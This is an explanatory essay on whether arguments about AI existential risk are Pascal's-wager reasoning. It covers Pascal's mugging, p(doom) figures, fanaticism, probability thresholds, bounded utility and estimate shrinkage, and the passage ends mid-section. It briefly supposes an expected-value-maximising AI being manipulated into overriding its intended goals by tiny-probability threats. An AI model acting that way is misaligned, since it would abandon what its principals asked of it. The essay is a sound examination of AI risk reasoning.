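# Is catastrophic risk from advanced AI a Pascalian bet or a substantial probability?

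## Two ways to argue from enormous stakes

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think that systems more capable than humans could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Writers on the subject call either outcome an *existential catastrophe*, and some want governments to take precautions now. Critics often reply that this reasoning repeats Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that it is rational to bet that God exists, however unlikely that is, because the prize is infinite. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how probable the catastrophe is and how much the argument for precaution relies on that probability.

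A law could forbid companies from releasing an advanced AI system until they have shown that it is safe. One way to argue for such a law is to accept that AI has only a one in a sextillion chance (a 1 followed by 21 zeros) of destroying humanity's future, but point out that this future could hold a septillion people (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of a thousand lives, and anyone who thinks that is too few to justify the law can assume a larger future population.

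Another argument for the same law rests on the claim that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone now alive. With about eight billion people on Earth, the expected loss is 800 million lives, before counting anyone not yet born.

Both arguments use the same calculation and reach the same conclusion, but they depend on evidence to different degrees. If the true probability were one in a billion rather than 10%, the expected loss among people now alive would drop from 800 million to eight, and the case for the law would more or less disappear. The argument from the far future would survive that correction, because a future with a hundred million times as many people would restore the total, so almost nothing anyone could learn about AI would count against it.

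### Pascal's wager

The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a coin game that costs $1 to enter and pays $3 on heads. The player is equally likely to gain $2 or lose $1, so the expected value is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2), or 50 cents. Someone who cares only about expected winnings should play.

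Blaise Pascal set out his wager in the notes that became the *Pensées* (1670). He did not try to prove that God exists. He thought that reason could not settle the matter, and asked which way it was better to bet. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's reconstruction the argument has three premises. Betting on God brings infinite value if God exists, while every other combination of bet and outcome has some finite value. A rational person gives God's existence a probability, *p*, that is above zero. And a rational person chooses the act with the highest expected value. With f₁, f₂ and f₃ standing for the finite values, the sums are:

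Bet on God: (∞ × *p*) + f₁ × (1 − *p*) = ∞

Bet against God: (f₂ × *p*) + f₃ × (1 − *p*) = a finite number

The size of *p* makes no difference, because half of infinity is infinite, and so is a trillionth of it. The same conclusion follows whether a reader thinks God is very unlikely to exist or gives it even odds.

The best-known objection is that there are many possible gods. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way, and later philosophers added Mormons, worshippers of Odin and followers of invented deities, each promised an infinite reward by their own god. Some defenders reply that when several bets all have infinite expected value, the more probable god should win. Even if they are right, the bettor needs evidence about which god is more probable, and Pascal had said that reason could decide nothing here.

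Other critics object to the infinite reward. Some doubt that infinite value makes sense, or that a human being could enjoy an infinite reward more than finitely. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek accept the infinite prize and show that it undermines the wager. If you roll a die and bet on God only if it lands on six, your expected value is still infinite, so rolling the die is as good as betting outright. Going out for a hamburger is just as good, since there is some small chance that you will come to believe in God anyway. If every act has the same infinite expected value, the wager gives no reason to choose one over another.

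Arguments of this shape appeared in earlier debates about technology policy. In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich criticised an argument for banning all research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Its proponents feared that the research could produce a strain of bacteria against which humans would be helpless, and they wanted a ban if this had "even the smallest possibility of occurring". The Stanford Encyclopedia interprets this as giving the disaster a value of minus infinity. On that reading, no safety record could justify allowing the research, because any probability of disaster above zero would be enough to ban it.

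### Pascal's mugging

The same problem can arise with finite stakes, which matters here because the far future of humanity is presumably finite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, showed this in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he does not get it. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 and so on, about 7.6 trillion levels high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

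Yudkowsky had in mind a formal rule called Solomonoff induction, which limits how improbable the victim can consider the threat, however absurd it seems to him. The rule gives a hypothesis a lower starting probability the longer the shortest computer program that describes it. A program for the mugger's threat would be long by ordinary standards, but not nearly long enough to make the threat as improbable as 3^^^^3 is large. Adding an arrow takes one more character and makes the stake unimaginably larger. The expected loss from refusing is therefore vast, and paying five dollars to avoid it looks worthwhile.

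The many-gods objection has less force here. Infinite rewards are all the same size, so it is easy to say that they cancel. Finite rewards cancel only if the probabilities on each side balance exactly, and there is no reason why they should. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than give the mugger money. He was worried about machine design. A person would dismiss the mugger, but an AI that calculated expected value strictly might let tiny differences between tiny probabilities override everything else it was meant to do.

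Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, presented the problem as a three-page dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at perhaps one in a thousand. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, and Pascal sensibly replies that so large a promise is much less likely to be kept. Then the mugger claims magic powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal gives one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has these powers and will use them as promised. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is now 100 happy days, compared with the one he would lose, and he hands over the wallet.

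He does so because Bostrom has him believe that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, with no upper limit on value, and gives him no aversion to risk. Decision theorists call a general willingness to accept such trades *fanaticism*. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later dialogue, the mugger wants a pint of beer and argues without magic, from plausible facts about the long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday act will change it. The argument that one chance in a sextillion justifies an AI law has the same structure.

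### How small is too small

People who discuss AI risk often ask one another for their *p(doom)*, the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. The Spectator (2025), which criticizes the habit as pseudo-scientific, explains that a p(doom) of 0.1 means a 10% chance that a superintelligence kills all humans in the coming decades. Others include disasters short of extinction or have a different period in mind, so two people who both say "10%" may be making different predictions.

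This reference distinguishes three sizes of probability. A *Pascalian argument* depends on multiplying a minute probability, far below one in a million, by a vast stake. A *small but ordinary probability* lies between about one in a million and 1%, a range in which people buy insurance and regulators set limits. A *substantial probability* is about 1% or more. These boundaries are a convention of this reference, and other writers would put them elsewhere or not draw them at all. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* (2025) observes that many people have debated how to answer the mugger, but few have discussed what probability or stake makes a bet Pascalian.

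Probabilities in the middle range cause the most confusion. Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, reports hearing people say they must be falling for Pascal's wager because they work on a risk they put at one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Lewis thinks this is a mistake. A risk a few orders of magnitude below 10% may well be a worse use of someone's time than a larger one, but an ordinary cost-benefit comparison can settle that. Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at around one in a hundred million, and points out that wearing a seatbelt is still sensible. That chance is well below one in a million, yet nobody would call the seatbelt a Pascalian bet, because buckling it takes a second and the stake is a few people's lives and health. An argument resembles the mugger's only if it combines a minute probability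 with a vast stake.

### The charge that AI risk is a Pascal's wager

The philosopher Derek Leben made the comparison in Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, citing Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Elon Musk and the writer Sam Harris as people worried about AI. He recalls an earlier scare in which most physicists called a catastrophe extremely unlikely, but none called it utterly impossible. He asks how probable the destruction of humanity must be before it outweighs every benefit of an activity. That is a good challenge to anyone who argues from the mere possibility of disaster.

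The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow made the same charge against an argument from the mere possibility of catastrophe in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), published on his site, Pluralistic. He had just shared a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning and now runs LawZero, an initiative to build safe and auditable AI as a public good. By Doctorow's account, Bengio insisted several times that the existence of the possibility made it irresponsible not to act. Taken alone, that argument is close to Pascal's, because it names no probability. But Doctorow also describes Bengio as very certain that AI is about to become superhuman and do terrible harm, and someone that certain does not need to argue from a small probability.

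In his own objection to the wager, Doctorow asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" He writes that the industry has spent more than $1.4 trillion and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants another two or three trillion. If superhuman AI still hasn't arrived by then, believers can always ask for more. This is a fair complaint about a bet that no result could settle. But that money is for building AI, and guarding against it with a safety law or a public research consortium would cost far less.

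Doctorow then offers those who fear AI a side-bet. He argues that limited liability corporations are artificial life forms that have already escaped human control, and he asks the worriers to first help build the open, auditable digital public goods that people need against those corporations today. If that victory leaves nobody able to build the dangerous AI, the crisis is over, and if the danger remains, he will bring the same skilled builders to fight it. The offer is attractive because people can accept it without agreeing on a probability, since in his view the public goods are worth having whether or not superhuman AI ever comes. Someone who expects that AI within a few years might still refuse, because the side-bet puts the fight against corporations first and there may not be time for both.

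People have also come to use the label more loosely. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) was already objecting that "Pascal's mugging" had come to mean any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. That definition would include the ordinary argument for buying fire insurance.

### The reply from those who worry about AI

Yudkowsky had answered this kind of charge on 18 March 2009, in a post called "The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy". MinibearRex (2013), a user of the forum LessWrong, quoted a summary from the forum's wiki when reopening discussion of the post. According to the summary, the size of the payoff is not the flaw in Pascal's wager, so people are wrong to dismiss a gamble as Pascalian just because its payoff is big. A large payoff does not mean that its probability is small or that opposite possibilities cancel it, as the rival gods do in Pascal's case.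 To show that an argument about AI is Pascalian, a critic has to show that the probability is minute.

Yudkowsky returned to the point more than once, at one stage in capital letters. A critic who quoted him in *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS* objected that any finite version of the wager works only if the victim assigns it a high enough probability. On this view, the danger is a probability set too high, and one in 2,000 can be as foolish as one in a quadrillion if nothing supports it. The objection is sound, and it limits what the 2009 reply can establish, because putting the probability at 10% makes an argument non-Pascalian in form without showing that the 10% is correct.

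In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), Yudkowsky rejected all Pascalian reasoning about human extinction. He argued that if one danger has only a tiny chance of deciding the fate of the world, there should be another with a larger chance that deserves the attention instead. He wrote that anyone who plans a life around a one in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certainly doomed in practice, so he disagrees with Lewis about the middle range of probabilities. He added that giving one more dollar to a large project is not a Pascal's wager, even though it barely raises the chance of success, as long as the project as a whole has a serious chance.

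Yudkowsky's main example is a conversation from the 1930s. The physicist Leo Szilard had seen that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and his colleague Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi what he thought. Fermi said "Nuts!", then explained that it was a remote possibility, then put it at ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky asks where the ten per cent came from. He knows of no physical reason to think a chain reaction unlikely, and he suspects that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's reply, he would have said one per cent, or one in 10,000, or whatever number let him dismiss the possibility. Anyone who refuses to act on tiny probabilities therefore has to be just as strict about clever arguments that a probability is tiny.

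*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for the 2025 book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, retells the story and states the limit, which is that a sufficiently remote possibility would not be worth thinking about even if we might die of it. The anecdote is weak evidence about AI because Yudkowsky chose a case in which the alarming idea turned out to be right, and one such case doesn't show how often alarming ideas are right. It does show that sceptics need reasons for a low probability as much as alarmists do for a high one.

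Ozy Brennan, who is not especially alarmed about AI, gives the fullest recent version of the reply in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* (2026). Brennan treats the one-in-a-sextillion argument as silly, for two reasons. First, people can reason tolerably well about chances of one in 100 or even one in 10,000, but at one in a billion they mostly confuse themselves. Second, at one in a sextillion, every other freak possibility matters just as much, including the chance that human extinction would be good because happier and more virtuous crabs would evolve. Brennan also points to the *optimizer's curse*, which is that the option that looks best on paper tends to be one whose value somebody has overestimated. The error is likely to be larger for more speculative options.

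But people in AI safety argue from substantial probabilities, according to Brennan, who asked a number of them for the chance of human extinction within ten years. They said 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. None of them gave a tiny figure and argued that the risk still mattered because of future generations. Brennan does not believe the high numbers, because the field attracts people who think AI will kill everyone and because 50% sounds moderate in a group where some say 99%. When pressed for a figure, Brennan says "maybe 1%".

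A 1% chance is a tenth of the lowest answer in the interviews, but Brennan still calls it an ordinary probability. About 1% of people speak Korean as their native language and about 1% have coeliac disease, and nobody needs special philosophy to think about either figure. Brennan adds that developers of malaria vaccines or sodium-ion batteries would be baffled if asked whether their work might kill everyone, whereas many AI developers answer with a number. Brennan thinks heavy regulation is justified when a technology might cause extinction and nobody can rule it out, and compares demanding certainty before regulating to the arguments companies once used to delay action on climate change and acid rain.

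In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay, one reader objected that Brennan had picked the wrong probability. When critics mention Pascal, the reader wrote, they often mean *strong longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices. The minute probability in that view is the chance that septillions of people will ever exist. A high risk of extinction this century makes that chance even smaller, so a large p(doom) strengthens the comparison with Pascal. The reader is right about any argument that depends on those septillions, including one that multiplies a 10% chance of extinction by an astronomical future. The objection does not apply to an argument that counts only the eight billion people alive now, and the reader agrees that a 10% chance of their deaths deserves a great deal of concern.

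Doctorow thinks that present techniques will not lead to intelligence, Brennan says 1%, and some of the people Brennan interviewed say 99%. They could all agree about Pascalian bets and still disagree about how large the probability of an AI catastrophe is and what evidence could settle it. They could also disagree about whose estimate should count, since the people who have studied the danger longest are often those who already believed in it. Even if they agreed on a figure, whether 1% or 10%, they would still have to decide which precautions it justifies and how much to give up for them.

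## What decision theory says about tiny and moderate probabilities

A hypothetical government can fund only one of three programmes. The sure option is certain to save a million lives. Option M, for moderate, removes a 5% chance that all eight billion people now alive will die. Option T, for tiny, has a 10⁻²⁰ chance (one in 100 quintillion) of bringing 10⁴⁰ happy people into existence, and otherwise achieves nothing. Many people would deny that creating a life is worth as much as saving one, but counting them equally gives T its best case. The expected number of lives is then one million for the sure option, 400 million for M and 10²⁰ for T.

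Someone who maximises expected value ranks T first, M second and the sure option last. Preferring M to the sure option is an ordinary judgement about risk, but preferring T to both is much harder to accept. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an online introduction to utilitarianism, illustrates the first preference with a smaller example, in which one charity is certain to save one person and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second charity will probably save nobody, but it saves ten people on average.

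M beats the sure option as long as the chance of catastrophe is above one in 8,000, because one eight-thousandth of eight billion is a million. M would still win if the 5% were 300 times too high, but not if it were 500 times too high. T, like the argument from a septillion future people, withstands far larger errors. If its probability were ten billion times too high, T would still be worth 25 times as much as M. Nobody has a method for telling a 10⁻²⁰ chance from a 10⁻³⁰ chance, and an arithmetic mistake in producing the figure is far more likely than either.

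*Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek, 2003) says that a repaired version of Pascal's argument would need, among other things, a prize so large that the exact probability of winning it becomes irrelevant. The argument from a tiny probability of AI catastrophe comes close to meeting that requirement, while the argument from a moderate probability plainly fails it.

### A chain of reasonable trades

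Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why a consistent theory has trouble accepting M while refusing T. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, which seems a good trade. Each further trade he offers multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years if it works, but the chance of that is less than one in 10²¹, and the holder dies that night.

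Each trade looked like an improvement, yet the whole series looks insane. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking risky options has to accept one of three unpleasant conclusions:

- **Recklessness.** The last ticket really is better than the first. For any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. This is nearly the same thing as fanaticism.
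- **Timidity.** At least one of the trades is a mistake. Somewhere along the chain, a very slight loss of probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however large.
- **Non-transitivity.** Every ticket is better than the one before it, but the last is not better than the first.

A coarser chain leads from the sure option to T. Each trade multiplies the lives by 50 and divides the chance by ten, so expected value rises fivefold. The first trade exchanges a certain million lives for a 10% chance of 50 million, the second gives a 1% chance of 2.5 billion, and the twentieth gives a 10⁻²⁰ chance of roughly 10⁴⁰. M belongs near the start of this chain, since its 5% chance lies between those of the first two gambles and it offers more lives than either. Someone who stops after the second trade has already accepted a lower chance than M's, and has not yet had to decide about the other eighteen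 trades.

Stopping at any point has a drawback, though, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with a raffle. A ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. An improved mechanism would save 10,000, but in 1% of wins it would malfunction and save 999. Anyone would want the improvement. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions, which is better still. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody if it malfunctions. A timid theory can deny that this final raffle is better than the original only by rejecting at least one of the improvements along the way.

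Giving up transitivity also has a well-known problem. Someone who would pay a penny for each of the devil's trades, and another to swap the last ticket for the first, ends up with the original ticket and less money. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think readers can reasonably become more confident in that option after seeing what the alternatives involve.

### Accepting the long shot

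Some philosophers conclude that T is the best option. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) starts with a donor choosing how to give away $2,000. A malaria charity would certainly save one life with the money. The donor could instead fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that should be common in the far future and might one day support infinitely many blissful lives. The chance that this donation makes the difference might be one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems wrong to him, but he does not trust the intuition. In studies he cites, jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false positive rate was one in 100 or one in a million, and many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. If people treat a 1% chance as zero, their aversion to acting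 on a probability of 10⁻²⁰ is poor evidence that doing so is wrong.

His positive case is that refusing is worse. Suppose you would never give up the sure million lives for a 10⁻²⁰ chance of anything. If some prize at 10⁻²⁰ is better than a sure benefit of one life, then a prize a million times larger at the same odds should be better than the sure million, which you have denied. Your ranking would then depend on scale, even though the two choices have the same structure. To avoid this, you must say that no prize at 10⁻²⁰ beats even the smallest certain benefit. But then there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

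Wilkinson's most unusual argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, about which archaeologists still have much to learn. If what matters is the total value in the world's history, your uncertainty about life there is part of your uncertainty about that total. Wilkinson shows that, for some very spread-out kinds of uncertainty, adding the unknown past to both options makes the long shot at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals. Almost every theory of rational choice then has to rank the long shot higher. Yet the opponent of fanaticism already knows that the long shot would stop being better if archaeologists settled the facts, whatever those turned out to be, so it seems absurd to need years of digging to reach that verdict.

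The argument's conclusion depends on uncertainty about the past being distributed in a particular way, and it would not apply to someone who knew enough about the past to rule out the extremes. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines the argument alongside a related one from Beckstead and Thomas. According to a later paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, Russell found compelling considerations on both sides and did not take a position.

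Fanaticism also has bad consequences. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on for ever. The expected value is infinite, so the gamble is better than any amount the player could actually win, and the player would always trade their winnings for another go. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory permits a gamble like this, whether or not it uses expected value.

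They also show that recklessness implies Pascal's conclusion that a tiny chance of infinite value beats a sure finite benefit. If some enormous finite prize at a one-in-a-trillion chance beats the sure benefit, an infinite prize at the same chance must beat it too. They imagine descendants who have become almost certain, correctly, that infinite value is unattainable. These people have vast resources and could build a utopia, but they spend nearly everything on research into infinite value and never become certain enough to stop.

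Fanaticism doesn't help M much either. It ranks M above the sure option, but M loses its funding as soon as somebody proposes a T. A fanatic might still reduce the risk of extinction, since a surviving civilisation is probably the best means to any astronomical prize. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that this is an odd reason, since by the same logic the main reason to avoid smoking would be the chance of living until somebody discovers how to give you infinite value. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson raises another difficulty for people who add up all future value and are neutral about risk. He argues that the evidence supports a spread of possible futures so wide that its expected value is undefined, in which case expected value theory cannot rank any real option above another. The figure of 400 million lives in M does not depend on that sum, because it counts only people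 already alive.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) defends this idea. Monton argues that people who maximise expected utility in the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason, so they should ignore such small probabilities however large the prize. Wilkinson reports that part of Monton's argument is that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long enough series of gambles, but people don't live long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble.

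With a threshold of one in a billion, T has no value. M's value is still 400 million expected lives, because 5% is 50 million times the threshold. Wilkinson's answer to the argument from short lives is that countless people make moral choices, so even very unlikely gambles may turn out well for the world as a whole. That answer might justify choosing T, but the case for M doesn't depend on it.

A rule to ignore probabilities below some threshold is difficult to state properly. Ten years of happy life might count as one outcome with a probability of one half, or as billions of slightly different ten-year lives, each with a probability below the threshold. A person who ignored all of those lives would turn down an excellent offer because of how it was described. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, identifies further problems with excluding improbable possibilities. An agent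 who does so becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same odds. The agent will also refuse any bet on an excluded possibility, however generous.

Small risks also accumulate. On a rough estimate, crossing a British road without looking carries an eight in a million chance of serious injury. Under a threshold of one in 10,000, a person could ignore that risk every time. But someone who crossed one road a day this way for 70 years would have nearly a one in five chance of being badly hurt. The threshold therefore has to apply to policies as well as single acts, which requires deciding which acts belong to the same policy.

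Beckstead and Thomas offer a more careful version, called *tail discounting*. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at either end up to a chosen probability, except to break ties. This removes the problem of how finely to divide outcomes, but verdicts still change abruptly at the threshold. Creating one life at odds just above it can be at least as good as creating 10⁸⁰ lives at odds just below it. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (Cibinel, 2023) raises a related problem. Some lotteries consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore, so the rule needs a procedure for recognising such lotteries. Cibinel argues that any such procedure either brings back fanatical verdicts or creates a different serious problem.

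These are good reasons to doubt that a threshold is a basic law of rationality, but they matter less to a ministry that wants a rule of thumb for deciding which proposals to read. The rule also gives no good reason to dismiss concern about extinction. Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that the case for prioritizing the far future holds even if people discount small probabilities.

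### Precautions against one-in-a-million risks

Wherever the threshold is set, it has to be low enough to justify precautions that sensible people already take. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight. Airliners have more than one engine and can reach an airport if one fails, crews rehearse engine failure in simulators, and pilots agree before each take-off how they will respond if an engine stops. The chance that an engine failure brings down a particular flight is below one in a million. Most pilots will never need this training, but passengers would still be appalled to learn that a pilot had skipped it.

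Civil engineers work at similar odds. Perhaps one building per million collapses each year, or fewer, partly because inspectors check for rare faults. The chance of an asteroid large enough to kill everyone hitting the Earth is even lower, between one in a million and one in ten million per century, yet governments pay for telescopes to find such asteroids and have tested a way of deflecting them. At one in a million, the expected loss among people now alive is 8,000 lives over a century. That is enough to justify some telescopes without counting trillions of future people, and the risk in M is 50,000 times larger.

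Societies may overspend on air safety and asteroid defense, but showing this requires comparing the cost of the precautions with the deaths they can be expected to prevent. That calculation multiplies the deaths a disaster would cause by its probability, even when the probability is one in a million. It would be strange to require this calculation for asteroids and then refuse it for a 5% risk because the risk comes from AI.

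Small probabilities are also easier to trust when they are based on a good record. Astronomers have counted craters and tracked thousands of asteroids, and airlines have logged millions of flights. There is no comparable record of civilisations building machines more capable than themselves. A 5% estimate for AI is large enough to act on, but it is much less secure than an airline's estimate of one in a million. A threshold rule does not account for this difference in reliability.

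### Limiting how much the stakes can count

The other standard way to reject T is to put a ceiling on value, or on *utility*, the number that a decision theory gives an outcome before multiplying by its probability. One function with a ceiling is

u(n) = 1 − exp(−n/10¹⁰),

where *n* is the number of lives gained. It rises almost in proportion at first, then flattens out and never reaches 1. The first billion lives add about 0.095. All the lives beyond 100 billion, however many there are, add less than 0.0001 between them.

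Saving eight billion lives has a utility of about 0.55, so a 5% chance of saving them has an expected utility of about 0.0275. The sure option has an expected utility of 0.0001. The prize in T has a utility of almost exactly 1, so T's expected utility is about equal to the probability of winning it, 10⁻²⁰.

| Rule | Sure option | M | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives | 1 million | 400 million | 10²⁰ |
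| Expected lives, ignoring chances below 10⁻⁹ | 1 million | 400 million | 0 |
| Expected utility with a ceiling | 0.0001 | 0.0275 | 10⁻²⁰ |

All three rules rank M above the sure option and differ only on T. The result depends little on the ceiling. Even with this ceiling, M would rank above the sure option at any chance of catastrophe above about one in 5,500.

A ceiling neatly stops the mugger, but it makes people extremely cautious when the stakes are already high. Under this function, saving ten billion lives for certain scores 0.63, so it beats a 50% chance of saving any larger number. Beckstead and Thomas find such extreme caution implausible, particularly when other people's lives are at stake. It is hard to see why saving a stranger should matter less because many other strangers are doing well.

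They also object that a ceiling makes decisions depend on distant events. Suppose that a faraway galaxy holds 100 billion happy people if a catastrophe is coming on Earth, and nobody if it is not. Nothing we do affects them. If their lives count towards *n*, utility is already close to the ceiling in exactly the cases where M would help, and M's score falls to about 0.000001. The sure option, which helps mostly when the galaxy is empty, still scores about 0.000095, so it ranks above M. The example is contrived, but no government should need to know how many people live in another galaxy before deciding whether to prevent eight billion deaths on Earth.

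Adopting a ceiling also doesn't settle the matter for someone who is unsure which theory is right. Beckstead and Thomas show that if that person handles moral uncertainty by expected utility too, any credence in an unbounded theory makes the combined utility unbounded. Even 99.9% confidence in the ceiling is not enough to exclude T. One way to avoid this is to follow only the theory one finds most credible, which means giving up expected utility for moral uncertainty.

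### The middle position

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that opponents of fanaticism have defended too strong a position. Most of them would refuse to make a sure sacrifice for a tiny chance of an enormous good, and presumably also for a tiny increase in a moderate chance, such as raising the odds of a wonderful future from 50% to slightly above 50%. Tarsney proves that nobody can refuse the second kind of trade in every case without having cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

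Always preferring a sure gain to a one-in-1,000 chance of something much larger can lead to a certain loss. Suppose a wheel has 1,000 equally likely slots, each worth 1,001 lives. You can add one life to every slot if you also take 1,001 lives away from slot one. Someone with this preference sees the trade as an improvement and accepts, then does the same for slot two, slot three and so on to the end. Every slot has now gained 1,000 lives and lost 1,001, so the person ends up with one life fewer wherever the wheel stops.

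Tarsney suggests that rational people may have no settled preference between the sure good and the long shot in some of these comparisons, as long as their earlier choices constrain their later ones so that they never complete the circle. He does not conclude that fanaticism is true, and on his view it is reasonable to decline T without a formula that explains why. This seems the most comfortable position for somebody who supports M, though it permits living with the paradox more than it solves it. How to value a very small reduction in a moderate risk is a further question, because M removes the whole 5%, which no single donation or career could do.

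### Shrinking speculative estimates

The rules so far take the probabilities as given. Another response to T is to ask why anyone believes the 10⁻²⁰, or the 10⁴⁰.

Suppose an official compares 100 programmes, each of which would actually save a million lives, using estimates that are typically off by 20% in either direction. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 million. The estimates are right on average, but choosing the highest one favours overestimates. This is the optimizer's curse, which Brennan raised against the one-in-a-sextillion argument. An option whose estimate could be wrong by a factor of a billion has a very good chance of coming top through error alone.

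The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning a judgement of what programmes usually achieve before looking at this one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this reasoning to argue against taking explicit expected-value estimates literally. In the simplest model, the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *s*, and the estimate *X* has an error with standard deviation *e*. The adjusted estimate is

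*X* × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

The adjustment barely changes an accurate estimate. If the error is as large as the estimate (*e* = *X*), the adjusted value rises with *X* only until *X* reaches *s*. Beyond that, larger estimates produce lower adjusted values.

If *s* is 100 million lives and the estimates for M and T both have errors as large as the estimates themselves, T falls from 10²⁰ lives to 0.0001. M falls from 400 million to about 24 million, which still easily beats the sure option. But if programmes usually achieve much less and *s* is only one million, M falls to about 2,500 lives and the sure option wins. The two options are about equal when *s* is around 20 million.

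Shrinkage is therefore a more serious challenge to M than a threshold or a ceiling. It is also the most useful of these responses, because a more accurate estimate of M would shrink less, which gives people a reason to improve the evidence. Its weakness is that it depends on the choice of prior. A bell curve makes huge effects almost impossible from the start, so part of the case against T is assumed, and a prior with thicker tails would shrink T less. It may also be a mistake to judge the chance of human extinction from the record of ordinary charities, since programmes that save a few thousand people are weak evidence of how often new technologies endanger everyone.

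### How far the 5% can fall

Applying the same caution directly to the probability is simpler. Suppose a worried researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and a sceptic puts it at one in 100,000. A minister who finds them equally credible could take the ordinary average, which is about 2.5%, or the geometric mean, which compares the estimates by their ratio and gives about one in 1,400. M would save 200 million expected lives under the first and 5.7 million under the second. It beats the sure option either way, but the choice between two respectable methods of averaging changes its value by a factor of 35.

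A sceptic with a strong argument for one in 100,000 would do more to weaken the case for M. If the minister fully accepted that figure, M would be worth 80,000 lives and the sure option would be better. The minister could then reject M without any objection to Pascalian bets, having concluded from the evidence that the risk is too small to justify this particular expense.

The minister may also doubt that any single number is right. Some philosophers think that thin evidence justifies only a range of probabilities, and Wilkinson notes that people often cannot settle on precise ones. If the range is one in 100,000 to 10%, M's expected lives range from 80,000 to 800 million, and the sure million falls within that range. Under a permissive rule, either choice is reasonable. Under a cautious rule that ranks options by their lowest expected value, the minister would choose the sure million. Beckstead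 and Thomas mention a worry that when the stakes are very large, such imprecision makes almost any option permissible.

A rule that permits almost anything doesn't support a critic of AI regulation, because it also permits the regulation. Imprecision also undermines the case for M only if the range of probabilities extends below one in 8,000. If the evidence justifies a range from 1% to 10%, M is worth between 80 million and 800 million lives and beats the sure option at every probability in the range.

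## The chance of catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

Option M removed the whole 5% risk, but real precautions remove only part of a risk. To decide whether an act is worthwhile, people need to know its *probability of making a difference*, which is the chance that the act prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

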